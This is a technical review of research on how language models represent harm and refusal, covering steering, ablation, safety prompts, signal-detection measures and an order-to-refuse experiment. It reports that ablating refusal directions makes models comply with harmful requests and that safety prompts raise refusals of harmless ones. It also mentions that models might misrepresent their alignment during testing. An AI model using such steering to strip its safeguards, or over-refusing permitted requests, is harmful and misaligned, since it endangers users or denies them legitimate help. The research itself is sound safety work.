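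In Qwen2, the two directions pushed the answers opposite ways, and Zhao and colleagues saw similar patterns in Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question. They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm, while the refusal direction mainly carries surface-level signals of refusal.

The answer "No" is ambiguous because it is both the negative answer to the question and a word that Zhao and colleagues count as a refusal. A model that really refused would decline to answer the question. A direction that favours negative words could produce "No" regardless of how it affected the model's assessment of harm.

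A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let the margin be the model's preference for "Certainly" over "No", and suppose it starts at −2 for a harmless request and +2 for a harmful one. Suppose also that the harmfulness direction adds 3 to the margin, and that the refusal direction adds the same 3 for harm but subtracts 6 by pushing towards "No". The table compares the resulting margins with Qwen2's typical answers.

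| Request | Intervention | Typical answer in Qwen2 | Margin in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | "Certainly" | −2 + 3 = +1 |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | "No" | −2 + 3 − 6 = −5 |
| Harmless | Refusal direction subtracted | "Certainly" | −2 − 3 + 6 = +1 |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | "No" | +2 − 3 = −1 |
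| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | "Certainly" | +2 − 3 + 6 = +5 |

These invented numbers have the same signs as the experiment's results. The experiment therefore can't rule out a refusal direction that strongly represents harm, because the push towards "No" would hide it. The task does establish that the two directions differ in their effects.

Different answer words would help separate harm recognition from refusal. Every version of the question that Zhao and colleagues print pairs "Certainly" with harm. If the model had to answer "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, the push towards "No" should disappear. In the example, adding the refusal direction to a harmless request would then give −2 + 3 = +1, and the model would call the request harmful. If the direction carried no information about harm, the answer would stay the same.

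The interventions also changed different sets of tokens. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every input token, including the template tokens just before the answer, where a push towards a particular word would act most directly.

They did run one comparison with the place of intervention held fixed. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests at several token positions and added each difference only to the tokens before the question. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the difference from the last instruction token turned the most answers into "Certainly". This supports a special connection between that token and judgements of harm better than the main result does.

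### Replications in 2026, and one that failed

Pushing a model along a harmfulness direction might change its answers simply because any large enough push disturbs the model. Zhao and colleagues don't report the obvious control, a random direction of the same length. A later research programme ran this control on one Llama model, with awkward results.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extended the work to GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it replies. It used matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help handling it honestly. This pairing removes much of the difference in topic and phrasing that confounds the earlier datasets. Along the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, the two sets were on average 5.01 standard deviations apart (d-prime). That direction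 had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with a refusal direction taken at a later token.

This apparently clean replication is harder to interpret because, in the same model, the two directions had a cosine of 0.977 when both came from the last instruction token. Reblitz-Richardson discounts that figure because the two contrasts overlap so heavily that a high cosine is close to guaranteed, but the contrasts in the original study also overlap heavily. If similar contrasts give nearly identical directions at one token and nearly perpendicular ones across two, much of the low cosine may come from using different token positions. During the chain of thought, the cosine between the refusal and harm directions was 0.49.

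The reply inversion results were mixed. Adding the harmfulness direction changed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) then repeated the Llama test on 100 items, comparing the harmfulness direction with 20 random directions of equal length at two strengths.

The harmfulness direction changed no answers at either strength. It moved the margin the wrong way, towards calling the requests safe, by an average of 2.1 at the lower strength and 2.6 at the higher. The random directions pulled the margins towards zero. Most margins were already close to zero, and at the 95th percentile the random directions flipped 61% of those answers at the lower strength and 83% at the higher. The original figure of 23% is therefore no evidence that the harmfulness direction had a specific effect.

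The Qwen result still stands, but only because nobody has tested it in the same way. Reblitz-Richardson relies heavily on it for the causal claim, even though the experiment lacked the control that invalidated the result of its companion experiment.

These results don't overturn the original experiments, because Llama 3.1 is a different model from Llama 3 and the control added its directions at a single layer, with a strength of half or all of the activation's own length. Zhao and colleagues' work on risk categories also provides a partial substitute for random directions. For hateful and violent requests in Qwen2, subtracting the harmfulness direction for that category changed the answer to "No" every time, but subtracting the one for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time. If any disturbance were enough to change the answer, the gap should have been smaller, unless the directions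 differed greatly in length. A proper control on the original three models would still be worth running and would take little compute.

### What spontaneous refusal draws on

Reblitz-Richardson tested how much a model's decision to refuse depends on harm, if the model represents harm separately from refusal. The experiment used OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, running it on matched requests and copying part of the activations from one run into the other. The measure is how much of the resulting change along the refusal direction each part reproduces.

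Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the change in refusal. Copying 16 directions that track general moral content reproduced 24% of the change in refusal, but 66% of the change along a direction for moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow sense of harm and only a little on the model's wider moral knowledge. With 42 pairs of requests, the gap between refusal and judgement is uncertain, because the confidence interval for a closely related measure of it includes zero. The harm direction also leaves about two thirds of the change in refusal unexplained, which is a large share if refusal depends on harm.

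In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the change in refusal and 79% of the change in judgement. Ablating the refusal direction also lowered the model's accuracy on 48 moral questions from 75% to 60.4%, while ablating random directions left it at about 74.7%. In OLMo and Qwen2.5 7B, ablating the refusal direction changed accuracy no more than ablating random directions did. So in at least one model, the direction labelled "refusal" is linked to moral judgement, as the worked example above allows.

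The representations of harm and refusal also seem to have different origins. In OLMo, the directions for moral content were almost complete by the end of pretraining, before any training to refuse. A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests in the pretrained model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the later refusal direction, which suggests that most of the refusal direction formed during safety training.

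### Separation by depth, and training the two together

A single cosine also omits a good deal of variation between a model's layers. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine between them peaked around layer 12 and dropped in the late layers, roughly 20 to 28. Zhao and colleagues got their strongest effects in Llama 3 at layers 9 and 11. If the two models are alike in this respect, adding either direction works best near the layers where the two directions are most similar, which would help explain why both cause refusals.

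Chua and colleagues also computed the refusal and harmfulness directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. They found the refusal direction by comparing refusing replies with harmful ones, and the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with benign ones. Both directions come from the same token positions, so a difference in position can't explain a low cosine between them. At layer 12, these two directions and the two from the prompt all lay close to a single axis. At layer 27, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, while each reply direction still resembled its counterpart from the prompt.

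This is some of the best evidence for separate representations, with two qualifications. Chua and colleagues single out layer 27 as the one where the directions are most separate, so the near-zero cosine partly reflects that choice. The average over harmful replies also appears in both differences with opposite signs. This alone would give a cosine of −0.5 if the three averages were equally far apart, so zero is not a neutral baseline. The general pattern recurred in all five model families they tested.

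They then used the separation to design a training method. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. On harmful requests, the method penalises the model by

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target that both cosines should reach. On harmless requests, it penalises any positive value of either. Similar penalties apply to the replies, and further terms train explicit refusals and keep answers to benign requests close to the original model's. Averaged over several kinds of attack, the success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5 7B, and over-refusal dropped below the original models' level. The directions themselves became much more alike in the trained layers, so whatever separation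 a model has depends on its training and isn't a fixed feature of the architecture.

The method trains a model to weaken its refusal signal on harmless requests. If an order to refuse works through the same signal, a model trained this way might become worse at obeying the order. This is untested, and the benchmarks that Chua and colleagues used would not reveal it, because they cover attacks, over-refusal and general capability.

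### Recognition that leads to no refusal

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) examines political censorship rather than the usual harmful requests. Frank studied how open models, most of them Chinese, handle topics such as the Tiananmen Square killings. The paper distinguishes detection, in which a model's activations encode that a topic is sensitive, from routing, the learned process that turns detection into a refusal, a slanted answer or a plain one.

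A probe's success at detecting sensitive prompts was nearly worthless as evidence on its own. Frank trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the activations of 24 sensitive prompts from those of 24 controls. It scored 100% at every layer tested in all nine models. It also scored 100% when distinguishing food from technology, and nearly always did so with randomly shuffled labels, because 48 points in thousands of dimensions can almost always be separated perfectly. In a harder test, Frank trained the probe on some topics and tried it on another. Accuracy at the best layer was between 93.8% and 100% in the eight models tested, so the models do have some general representation of political sensitivity.

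That representation often doesn't lead to refusal. Yi-1.5-9B encoded the sensitivity of political prompts but never refused them in English, and refused only 6.2% of them in Chinese. Frank left this model out of the main results because of data quality problems, so it is a weak example. GLM-Z1-9B, a stronger example, answered all 32 sensitive prompts in English and refused 18.8% of those in Chinese.

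Likewise, a d-prime of 5.01 for harm shows that someone can read harm from the activations of GPT-OSS, but not that GPT-OSS uses this information when it decides whether to refuse.

Frank also compared the political direction with a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests. In four of five models, the cosine between the two was close to zero at almost every layer. The exception, GLM-4-9B, reached 0.93 in an early layer, but only 0.16 with a broader set of political prompts. An earlier estimate from eight pairs of safety prompts gave Yi a cosine of 0.83, which fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank therefore recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

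These cosines don't show that political and safety refusals work separately, because the political direction compares sensitive topics with ordinary ones. Yi almost never refuses the sensitive ones, so its political direction is very unlikely to represent refusal. A model may represent two concerns quite differently when it detects them and still refuse both through the same mechanism later. This may also be true of harm and an order to refuse.

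### The predicted profile of an instructed refusal

Suppose a system prompt orders a model to refuse everything, and a user asks how nuclear fission differs from fusion. The question is harmless, so the harmfulness reading should be low. If the order works through the same decision to refuse as a harmful request does, the refusal reading should be high.

| Request | Harmfulness reading at the last instruction token | Refusal reading at the last template token |
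|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | High | High |
| Harmless, answered | Low | Low |
| Harmful, answered | High in many cases | Low |
| Harmless, over-refused | Low | High |
| Benign, refused under an order | Low (predicted) | High (predicted) |

Over-refused requests already have this profile, so models can produce it. But these requests are an imperfect guide, because they usually contain a word like "kill" or "strangle" that may set off a learned reaction. The physics question contains no such word, so the refusal has to come from the order.

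If the harm and refusal readings were both high, the order to refuse would have made the model represent a harmless question as harmful. If both were low and the model still refused, then either instructed refusal uses a mechanism that the spontaneous refusal direction doesn't capture, or the decision to refuse forms only after the last template token, perhaps in the chain of thought.

Measuring harmfulness at the last instruction token would need some care, because a system prompt comes before the request and the activation there can already reflect the order. An order that calls the questions dangerous might raise the harmfulness reading by its wording alone. Any system prompt might also shift the activations away from centres computed without one, so the fair comparison is with an unrelated order of similar length, such as an order to answer in French. If the user puts the order after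 the question, the last instruction token is part of the order.

Nobody appears to have measured both harm recognition and the decision to refuse on benign requests that come with an order to refuse. Zhao and colleagues, Chua and colleagues, Frank, and Reblitz-Richardson did not include this condition in their experiments. Reblitz-Richardson came close by starting GPT-OSS's chain of thought with a passage arguing that a benign request would assist a harmful act and that the safe course was to decline. The model then refused all seven requests tested this way. But the passage both asserts harm and recommends refusal, so the test can't separate their effects. A later section describes an experiment that comes closer by giving harmful and harmless requests the same order to refuse.

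## System prompts that ask for caution

Many system prompts ask a model to be careful without ordering it to refuse anything. The official Llama 2 prompt, for example, tells the model to be as helpful as possible while being safe, and to keep harmful, unethical or illegal content out of its answers. Safety prompts like this usually make a model refuse more harmful requests. They might do this by helping the model recognize harm it would otherwise miss, or by making it more likely to refuse any request without changing how well it recognizes harm.

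A safety prompt that makes a model more ready to refuse should also make it refuse some harmless requests, whereas one that only improves its recognition of harmful requests should not. In the first case, the prompt works somewhat like a weak order to refuse, and its effect on the activations is a clue to how a real order works.

### How safety prompts move requests

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested the two explanations on eight 7-billion-parameter chat models. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "how to" questions, one harmful and one harmless, that shared a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They dropped pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, checked the rest by hand and matched the lengths. The harmful and harmless questions in the remaining 100 pairs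 differ far less in topic and phrasing than AdvBench and Alpaca do.

Each model answered every question 20 times without a safety prompt and 20 times with each of three safety prompts: the official Llama 2 prompt, a shortened version of it, and a slightly modified Mistral prompt. None of the three mentions refusing.

The refusal direction in this study doesn't come from a difference in means. Zheng and colleagues took the activation at the last template token in the top layer and used principal component analysis to reduce it to a few numbers, g(x). They then fitted a logistic regression,

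log(p / (1 − p)) = w · g(x) + b

where p is the probability that the model refuses. The regression learns from the share of the 20 replies that were refusals, and w is the refusal direction. A harmful question that the model refuses only 30% of the time therefore counts mostly as an answered one. A separate regression of the same form uses the harm labels instead.

This separates refusal from harm better in some models than in others. Without a safety prompt, Llama 2 refused the harmful questions in all 2,000 replies and the harmless ones in 54 of 2,000, so its refusal rates nearly match the harm labels. The first version of Mistral's 7B model refused the harmful questions in only 953 of 2,000 replies, so the two regressions can differ more.

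In plots of the reduced activations, harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't visibly widen the gap. The prompts moved both kinds of question in similar directions, usually partly towards refusal. Zheng and colleagues conclude that safety prompts make refusal more likely overall without clearly improving the recognition of harm.

The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of 20 replies was of this kind, with and without the official Llama 2 prompt.

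| Model | Harmful, answered: no prompt | Harmful, answered: safety prompt | Harmless, refused: no prompt | Harmless, refused: safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| Code Llama Instruct | 4 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Orca 2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Instruct 0.1 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Mistral Instruct 0.2 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
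| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 58 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Llama 2 already refused all of these harmful questions, so it had no room to improve, but the share of harmless questions it refused at least once rose from 4% to 21%. Refusals made up only 5.6% of its individual replies to harmless questions, up from 2.7%, so the 21 affected questions still got an answer most of the time. Other models can refuse harmless requests much more often. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, one safety prompt raised Qwen3-VL's refusals of benign requests to 43.7% on one test set.

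The study's weak point is that it reads activations at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues, whose evidence suggests that this position mainly reflects refusal, name the study among papers that interpret the grouping of requests there as a grouping by harm. If they are right, a safety prompt could sharpen a model's recognition of harm at the last instruction token without any change in the plots. Using the top layer makes the problem worse, because its output feeds directly into the choice of the reply's first token. However, harmful and harmless questions were largely separate even in models that answered about half the harmful ones, so the grouping doesn't simply reflect whether the model answered. Repeating the measurement at the last instruction token, in the middle layers, would test recognition more fairly.

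Zheng and colleagues also trained safety prompts directly, replacing the words with adjustable vectors. They trained these vectors to move harmful questions along the refusal direction and harmless ones the opposite way. When they started from the official Llama 2 prompt, the training cut compliance with AdvBench requests from 10.3% to 1.4% on average, and refusals of new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. Compliance was 10.0% when they left out the part of the training that used the refusal regression, but 0.5% when they left out the part that used the harm regression.

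The refusal regression is evidently the useful one for changing behaviour. The result also shows that text-like input at the start of a prompt can reduce both kinds of error at once, though training used harm labels to decide which way to push each question.

### Separating recognition from readiness

Refusal rates alone are hard to interpret when correct and mistaken refusals rise together. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, splits these rates into two measures. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies this method to system prompts.

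The theory assumes that each request produces some amount of evidence for refusing, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The two measures are

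d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Discriminability (d′) measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion (c) measures the threshold for refusing, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

Suppose a model refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones. Then d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2, and c is 0. The table compares two safety prompts that both raise the refusal rate for unsafe requests to 93%.

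| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 84% | 16% | about 2 | 0 |
| Prompt that lowers the threshold | 93% | 31% | about 2 | about −0.5 |
| Prompt that improves discrimination | 93% | 7% | about 3 | 0 |

An evaluation that used only harmful requests would give both prompts the same score.

Zheng and colleagues published counts of individual replies, which allow the same calculation. In Vicuna, the official Llama 2 prompt raised refusals of harmful questions from 1,941 to 1,994 out of 2,000 and refusals of harmless ones from 5 to 48. With a small standard correction for extreme rates, d′ stays at about 4.7 while c falls from about 0.4 to −0.4, so the prompt changed almost nothing except the model's readiness to refuse.

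Mistral Instruct 0.1 is a less clear case. Its refusals of harmful questions rose from 953 to 1,953, while its refusals of harmless ones rose only from 0 to 9. Most developers would welcome that change, but we can't tell from the counts whether the prompt improved discrimination in this model. With no false alarms at the start, z(FA) is minus infinity, so any finite value of d′ depends on the correction. Zheng and colleagues also measured the two kinds of refusal differently. They searched for stock phrases in replies to harmless questions but counted any safe reply to a harmful question as a refusal.

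### What the wording of a prompt changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families and tested them on 13 models. Each family has its own priority: answer directly, refuse, ask for clarification, weigh the evidence, follow the instruction hierarchy, distrust text from outside sources, offer safe help, or analyse harmful text without acting on it. Each family has vague prompts, explicit ones, and explicit ones with a fallback for unclear cases. A vague prompt from the Refuse family reads "Be safety-first when responding", and that family's explicit prompts tell the model to decline harmful requests. None of the 72 prompts orders a model to refuse benign requests.

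Ten open models replied to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every system prompt. The table gives each factor's effect as partial eta squared, which is the variation the factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the statistical model leaves unexplained.

| Factor | Effect on criterion c | Effect on discriminability d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
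| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.188 | 0.014 |

All 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts than under Answer prompts, and the average criterion was 0.302 under Refuse prompts and 0.553 under Answer prompts. Clearer prompts also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for explicit prompts with a fallback, while d′ hardly changed (2.36 and 2.41).

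These shifts have modest effects. If d′ stays at 2.37, roughly its average, moving from the Answer criterion to the Refuse criterion raises the refusal rate from about 74% to 81% for unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% for safe ones.

The raw differences in d′ and c can't be compared directly because the two measures are on different scales. Answer and Refuse prompts differed by 0.25 in c, and a change of that size moves both z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25. Answer prompts gave a d′ of 2.46 and Evidence prompts 2.25, a gap of 0.21, which requires each to move by only about 0.1.

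Prompts to answer directly gave better discrimination than prompts to weigh the evidence, and the scoring could explain part of the difference. A clarifying question counts as a non-refusal, and about a third of all replies were clarifications. If a prompt leads a model to ask a clarifying question about a harmful request instead of refusing it, the measured d′ falls even though the model has given no harmful help.

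The three frontier models add little to these results. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had usable data on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests, and the 28 that all models shared included eight unsafe ones. The main finding holds for the ten open models alone, where the effect of prompt family was 0.360 on the criterion and 0.063 on discriminability.

The labels are another source of error. Llama 3.1 8B was the first-pass judge and was given only the reply. After adjudication, the final labels matched one human rater's on 68.6% of 105 replies. But most disagreements were about safe help, and the labels matched on 18 of the 21 replies that the rater called refusals.

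Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that d′ describes refusal behaviour and doesn't directly measure whether a model recognizes harm. Since models can represent harm separately from refusal, a prompt might improve recognition without changing any refusals, and d′ would stay the same. The study does show that ordinary safety wording mostly moves the threshold. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in post-training, which mainly strengthens the step that turns recognized harm into refusal.

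Adding a direction to a model's activations can also move a threshold by itself. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a different decision, whether a situation warrants an action such as using a tool. Adding a direction made a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model call a tool in 55% of cases instead of 37%, and the criterion c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. They then trained four models to imitate copies of themselves with such a direction added, which moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity, their term for discriminability. A prompt that pushes every request along a refusal direction could work the same way, but Dong and colleagues did not test safety prompts.

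### Guidance that lowers refusals

Instructions can also make a model less likely to refuse. When a user writes about suicidal thoughts, a model sometimes replies that it can't help, which may leave them without support. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied such replies in eight models, using about 3,200 posts from three collections. These refusals resemble over-refusal because the posts typically express distress rather than ask for harmful help.

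They computed a direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, after removing the harmful ones that mentioned suicide or self-harm. They then measured how far each post's activation at the final prompt token extended along this direction. To test whether this measure predicts refusal, they used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused post scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one (0.5 is chance). For explicit refusals, AUROC was 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. A direction built without any material on suicide therefore predicts these refusals fairly well.

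Most of the other models refused too rarely to test. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.94 on one collection, where it explicitly refused only 23 times. When the researchers also counted vague replies and replies that only sent the user elsewhere, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.83 on one collection and 0.49 on another, with about 20 cases in each.

In subsets chosen to contain many refusals, ablating the direction cut Phi-4-mini's explicit refusal rate from 20–31% to under 1%, and Llama's to zero. Ablating a random direction had much less effect. But after the refusal direction was ablated, both models named the risk of suicide or self-harm less often, and the share of replies with a problem such as ignoring signs of danger or giving inaccurate information rose in five of six comparisons. The direction may therefore carry some information about danger as well as refusal.

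Goel and colleagues next added guidance, developed with clinicians, that the model should acknowledge the user's distress, attend to immediate safety and point to human help. With this guidance, activations extended less far along the direction, by about 2 to 4 standard deviations in Phi-4-mini and 0.9 to 2.8 in Llama, and the models refused less often. To test whether the shift caused the drop in refusals, they subtracted an equal amount from the activations without guidance and added it back to those with guidance. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the model refused or avoided engaging, for one collection.

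| Condition | Phi-4-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 37.4 | 29.6 |
| No guidance, shift subtracted | 16.3 | 16.9 |
| No guidance, random shift of equal size | 38.7 | 26.4 |
| Guidance | 18.5 | 1.8 |
| Guidance, shift added back | 47.0 | 0.7 |
| Guidance, random shift of equal size | 6.5 | 0.4 |

In Phi-4-mini, the guidance appears to work partly through the direction computed from harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting the shift imitates the guidance, and adding it back restores refusals. But the model then refuses more often than it does without guidance, so the intervention doesn't exactly reverse the guidance. The researchers applied an estimated average shift at every token, which may be stronger than the guidance's own effect.

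In Llama, by contrast, adding the shift back restored no refusals, so the guidance must also reduce them in some other way. The direction still influences refusals under guidance, because a much larger addition on the same collection raised them to 31%, while a random addition of that size left them at 0.5%. But the shift that the guidance produces is too small to account for its effect on Llama's replies.

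Goel and colleagues chose layer 16 of Phi-4-mini partly because the direction there predicted refusals of these Reddit posts, which also weakens the result. They repeated the test on the posts at layer 21, which they had chosen using only general harmful and harmless instructions. Adding the shift back with guidance still raised refusals from 1.7% to 8.2%, compared with 2.0% for a random shift. Subtracting it without guidance cut refusals from 35.3% to 18.7%, but a random shift also cut them to 24.0%, which means much of the drop wasn't specific to the direction.

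In another condition, the prompt told the model which signs of suicidal distress a classifier had found in the post, but left out the clinicians' guidance on how to respond. Llama's refusals on the Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of replies with at least one problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. The clinicians' guidance alone lowered refusals to 1.4% and the share of replies with problems to 2.6%. This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of information from that of instructions, because the prompt with the classifier's findings also asked for a compassionate and practically helpful reply.

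Even where the direction controls refusal, it explains little of the improvement in the replies. When the shift was added back in Phi-4-mini under guidance, refusals rose above the unguided level in the collection shown in the table. Still, only 9.6% of the replies had a problem, compared with 35.3% without guidance.

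## Harmful and harmless requests under the same order to refuse

Unlike a safety prompt, which leaves a model some choice about what to refuse, an order to refuse everything makes the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. If both sets of requests come with this same order, the difference in means between them should show what is left of the usual direction when refusal no longer varies.

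Siu and colleagues ran this experiment on six models as a stress test for COSMIC, their method of choosing a direction. They were concerned that a model might misrepresent its alignment or abilities during testing, and they treated a model that refuses everything as the worst case. They ordered the models to answer any prompt with the words "I can't fulfill that request." Gemma models have no system prompt, so for them the order comes before the user's request.

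### Choosing a direction without reading replies

The standard procedure scores a candidate direction by whether the reply starts like a refusal. That score doesn't work here, because the order to refuse makes the model refuse harmless requests even without an added direction. COSMIC scores directions by comparing activations instead.

The candidates are ordinary differences in means between 180 harmful and 180 harmless requests, one for each layer at each of the last five template tokens. COSMIC then runs 100 further requests of each kind and averages the activations at the first token of the reply. Let a be the average for harmless requests and a₊ the same average with the candidate added. Let b be the average for harmful requests and b₋ the same average with the candidate ablated. The score is

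cos(a₊, b) + cos(a, b₋)

A candidate direction scores well if adding it makes the model's activations on harmless requests resemble those on harmful ones, and ablating it makes activations on harmful requests resemble those on harmless ones. COSMIC computes this score only over the tenth of the layers where activations on the two kinds of request are least similar.

Suppose the two averages are a = (10, 0, 0) and b = (10, 5, 0). Adding the candidate (0, 5, 0) to a gives b, and ablating it from b gives a, so it scores 2. The candidate (0, 0, 5) scores only about 1.69, because adding it gives a cosine of 0.8 and ablating it leaves the original cosine of 0.89. The scores would be the same whether the second axis stood for harm, refusal or a mixture, because the formula doesn't depend on what the model does.

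COSMIC keeps the standard procedure's limits on layers and side effects and adds a filter that removes late-layer candidates at the last template token. Because a change there comes right before the reply, it can alter the activations being compared without affecting refusal.

On ordinary requests, COSMIC and the standard procedure selected the same layer or adjacent layers in all seven models where both found a direction for linear steering.

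### Where the order enters

Siu and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In one, they added the order to refuse only to the requests used to select a direction, so the candidate directions were still computed from requests without it. In the other, they also added the order to the requests used to compute the candidates. Only this version computed the direction from harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses alike.

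The COSMIC paper tested the chosen directions on 512 harmful and 512 harmless requests, all without the order to refuse. The results therefore concern spontaneous refusal and don't show whether ablating any of these directions would make a model disobey the order. COSMIC's selection process may even reject directions that would. If it checks for side effects on harmless requests that include the order, ablating such a direction would change the model's predictions, and the direction would fail the check.

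Each cell in the table gives two percentages. The one before the arrow is from the version that used the order only in selection, and the one after it is from the version that also used the order in the data. Linear steering is ordinary ablation and addition, and affine steering is the variant that restores the amount of the direction normally found on harmless requests.

| Model | Compliance with harmful requests, linear ablation | Refusal of harmless requests, linear addition | Compliance with harmful requests, affine ablation | Refusal of harmless requests, affine addition |
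|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83 → 78 | 46 → 38 | 78 → 76 | 30 → 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 → 84 | 100 → 95 | 84 → 43 | 98 → 96 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89 → 17 | 63 → 1 | 57 → 19 | 63 → 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90 → 55 | 76 → 36 | 81 → 48 | 95 → 66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 → 5 | 3 → 6 | 53 → 2 | 76 → 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46 → 38 | 100 → 83 | 78 → 11 | 98 → 46 |

Adding the order to refuse only during selection made little difference. Compliance after ablation stayed within 2 percentage points of the results with no order, and COSMIC picked the same token and layer as before in 10 of 12 cases. The score relies on a difference between harmful and harmless requests, so some difference evidently remains under the order.

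In Llama 3.1 70B, linear addition used the same token, layer and data as in the run without the order, so the vector should have been the same. But it produced 24 percentage points fewer refusals. With that much noise, the drop from 46% to 38% in the table is too small to interpret.

In the selection-only version, the linear results for Gemma 2 27B probably don't test anything. COSMIC chose layer 0, where the activations are the embeddings of the template tokens, before attention has added any information about the request. These embeddings are the same for every request, so the difference in means should be zero. Compliance of 0% and refusal of 3% are about what one would expect from an unsteered model.

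When the data also included the order, linear ablation worked better than before in Llama 3.1 8B but almost stopped working in Qwen 2.5 72B. In most models, COSMIC also selected a different token or layer, which could account for part of the change. In Llama 3.1 8B, it switched from the fifth-last template token at layer 10 to the last one at layer 11, so the 21-point gain may come mostly from a better position rather than from the order.

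The token and layer stayed the same only for linear steering in the two largest models, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the experiment. Both directions come from the fifth-last template token, the marker that closes the user's turn. The order to refuse made almost no difference to ablation in Llama 3.1 70B, but in Qwen 2.5 72B it cut compliance by 72 points and nearly eliminated the effect of addition.

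### Harm alone, or a refusal beneath the order

When the model is ordered to refuse every request, the direction between harmful and harmless requests has two possible readings. On the harm reading, refusal is the same in both sets and cancels out, so the direction represents only harm. On the persistence reading, a harmful request still triggers the model's spontaneous refusal in addition to the ordered one, so the direction represents refusal as well as harm.

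Siu and colleagues favour something like the persistence reading. They conclude that refusal stays linearly separable under the order to refuse, and that COSMIC can distinguish genuine refusals from deceptive ones. But the experiment separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the difference in harm alone would be enough to separate them.

We can make the difference precise with the toy model from the first section, which has axes h for harm, r for refusal and o for the order. The table shows three possible outcomes when a harmful request comes with the order. In the last row, ordered refusal has its own axis, q.

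| Assumption | Harmful request with the order | Harmless request with the order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order already brings refusal to its maximum | 3h + 4r + 3o | 4r + 3o | 3h |
| The two refusals add up on one axis | 3h + 8r + 3o | 4r + 3o | 3h + 4r |
| Each kind of refusal has its own axis | 3h + 4r + 4q + 3o | 4q + 3o | 3h + 4r |

The first row is the harm reading, and the other two are versions of the persistence reading. Those two versions give the same difference, although spontaneous and instructed refusal share an axis in only one of them. So even clear proof of persistence wouldn't show whether the two kinds of refusal use the same direction. Wang and colleagues address that question more directly by ablating a direction while the order is in force, as the next section describes.

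Under the persistence reading, steering should work about as well as usual, since the direction is unchanged. Under the harm reading, the results should depend on how each model gets from harm to refusal. Adding 3h to a harmless request doesn't add refusal directly, so the model will refuse only if later layers derive refusal from harm. Ablating h ends the refusal only if it removes harm early enough to keep the 4 units of r from forming, because it doesn't remove them once they have formed.

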